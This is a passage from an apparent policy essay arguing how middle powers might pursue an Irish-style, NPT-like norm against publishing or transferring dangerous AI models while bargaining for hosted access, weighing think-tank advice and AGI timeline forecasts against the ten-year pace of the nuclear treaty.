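MIRI's researchers share the fear of superintelligence, but they think a nonproliferation agreement must include the United States, China and the states that control the chip supply, though not every country. They also expect small countries to be among the most reluctant to join early because monitoring would cost them more relative to their economies. If the researchers are right, Canada or Singapore would be more useful persuading the United States and China than trying to coerce them.

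### Bargaining for access instead

Many analysts would advise these governments to secure their own position rather than pursue a norm. In the Carnegie paper *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Brookings thinks no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve a real choice between the two. Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend that a country find a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut it off. Chatham House likewise suggests specialising in one part of that chain. Rachman is gloomier and warns that smaller nations are "already dangerously dependent".

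Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has the most detailed plan for bargaining. It advises middle powers to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies. It also advises them to host data centres, invest in AI companies and adopt the technology widely, so that the United States would lose more by cutting them off. If the United States refused the deal, Forethought says, they should be ready to turn to China, and countries that make chips or chip-making equipment could threaten to sell to China instead.

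This advice assumes that the country has something Washington needs, which is true of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea but less true of Switzerland or Singapore. The threat to turn to China would also be dangerous for Canada and hardly believable from Israel. A guarantee from Washington may not be worth much, given that Anthropic's foreign partners had access to Mythos for less than two weeks.

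A government could support an Irish-style norm and still bargain for access to AI. The Irish wording would allow hosted access, so it could promise not to train or publish dangerous models and ask for reliable hosted access in return, much as the NPT offered peaceful nuclear energy to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Forethought already advises middle powers not to build their own frontier models, so they would be giving up something they were unlikely to get.

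However, Washington may see no reason to offer anything in return for a promise from countries it does not regard as competitors. That depends partly on how far behind the followers are. Winter-Levy and his colleagues distinguish futures by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap becomes large, the United States will restrict its best models without any norm, and other countries will badly want guaranteed access. If it stays small, capable models will keep spreading through published weights, and a rule against transfers will be most needed but hardest to get. The current gap of a few months is closer to the small-gap case, so a promise by Canada or France not to publish weights has some value now and might have less later.

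### The time available

Aiken submitted his first draft resolution in October 1958, and the NPT opened for signature nearly ten years later, in July 1968. The First Committee's 2026 session is over. A sponsor that began at the next one, in October 2027, and moved at Ireland's pace would have its equivalent of resolution 1665 at the end of 2030 and a treaty open for signature in the summer of 2037.

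Forecasts of advanced AI differ enormously, partly because people are predicting different things.

| Forecast | Date | Where an Irish-paced campaign would be |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg of Google DeepMind: better than even odds of "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | Just past its first committee vote |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind: artificial general intelligence | 2028 or 2029 | On its second or third text |
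| Median superforecaster: AI outperforms strong professionals in nearly all desk work | 2047 | Ten years after the treaty |
| Median expert, same milestone | 2050 | Thirteen years after the treaty |

Digg reported Legg's estimate in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's in *"It's Soon"* (2026). The two later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and assume that the milestone arrives this century. The institute polled its panel in the spring, before most of this year's striking results in mathematics, so its members might give earlier dates now. People who run AI companies have reasons to sound optimistic. But a moderate chance of general AI before 2030 would be enough for a government to conclude that ten years is too long, even if it does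 not accept the earliest dates.

Delay also does more harm than it did in the 1960s. The bomb became cheaper slowly, but if the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, it will fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. A training run that now takes 10²⁴ operations would then take one H100 chip less than five hours. The decline may well not stay that steady for ten years, but even five years of it would put today's restricted models within reach of a small company, long before a treaty that took as long as the nuclear one opened for signature.

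Some of the Irish delay was avoidable. Most of the time after 1961 went on the dispute over the NATO fleet, and Axworthy's treaty took only fourteen months after he issued his challenge. States could agree on an AI text nearly as fast if the great powers wanted one, because their companies can change a publication policy in a day. A serious accident might make the great powers want one. The sponsor would then be most useful if it had already prepared the groundwork, particularly an agreed definition of a dangerous model and wording that allowed hosted access.

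The timing of American presidential terms also matters. Eisenhower's government abstained on the Irish text in 1960, and Kennedy's accepted a similar one in its first autumn. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a campaign that began in 2027 would have two years of debate behind it and a third text ready by the next administration's first autumn.
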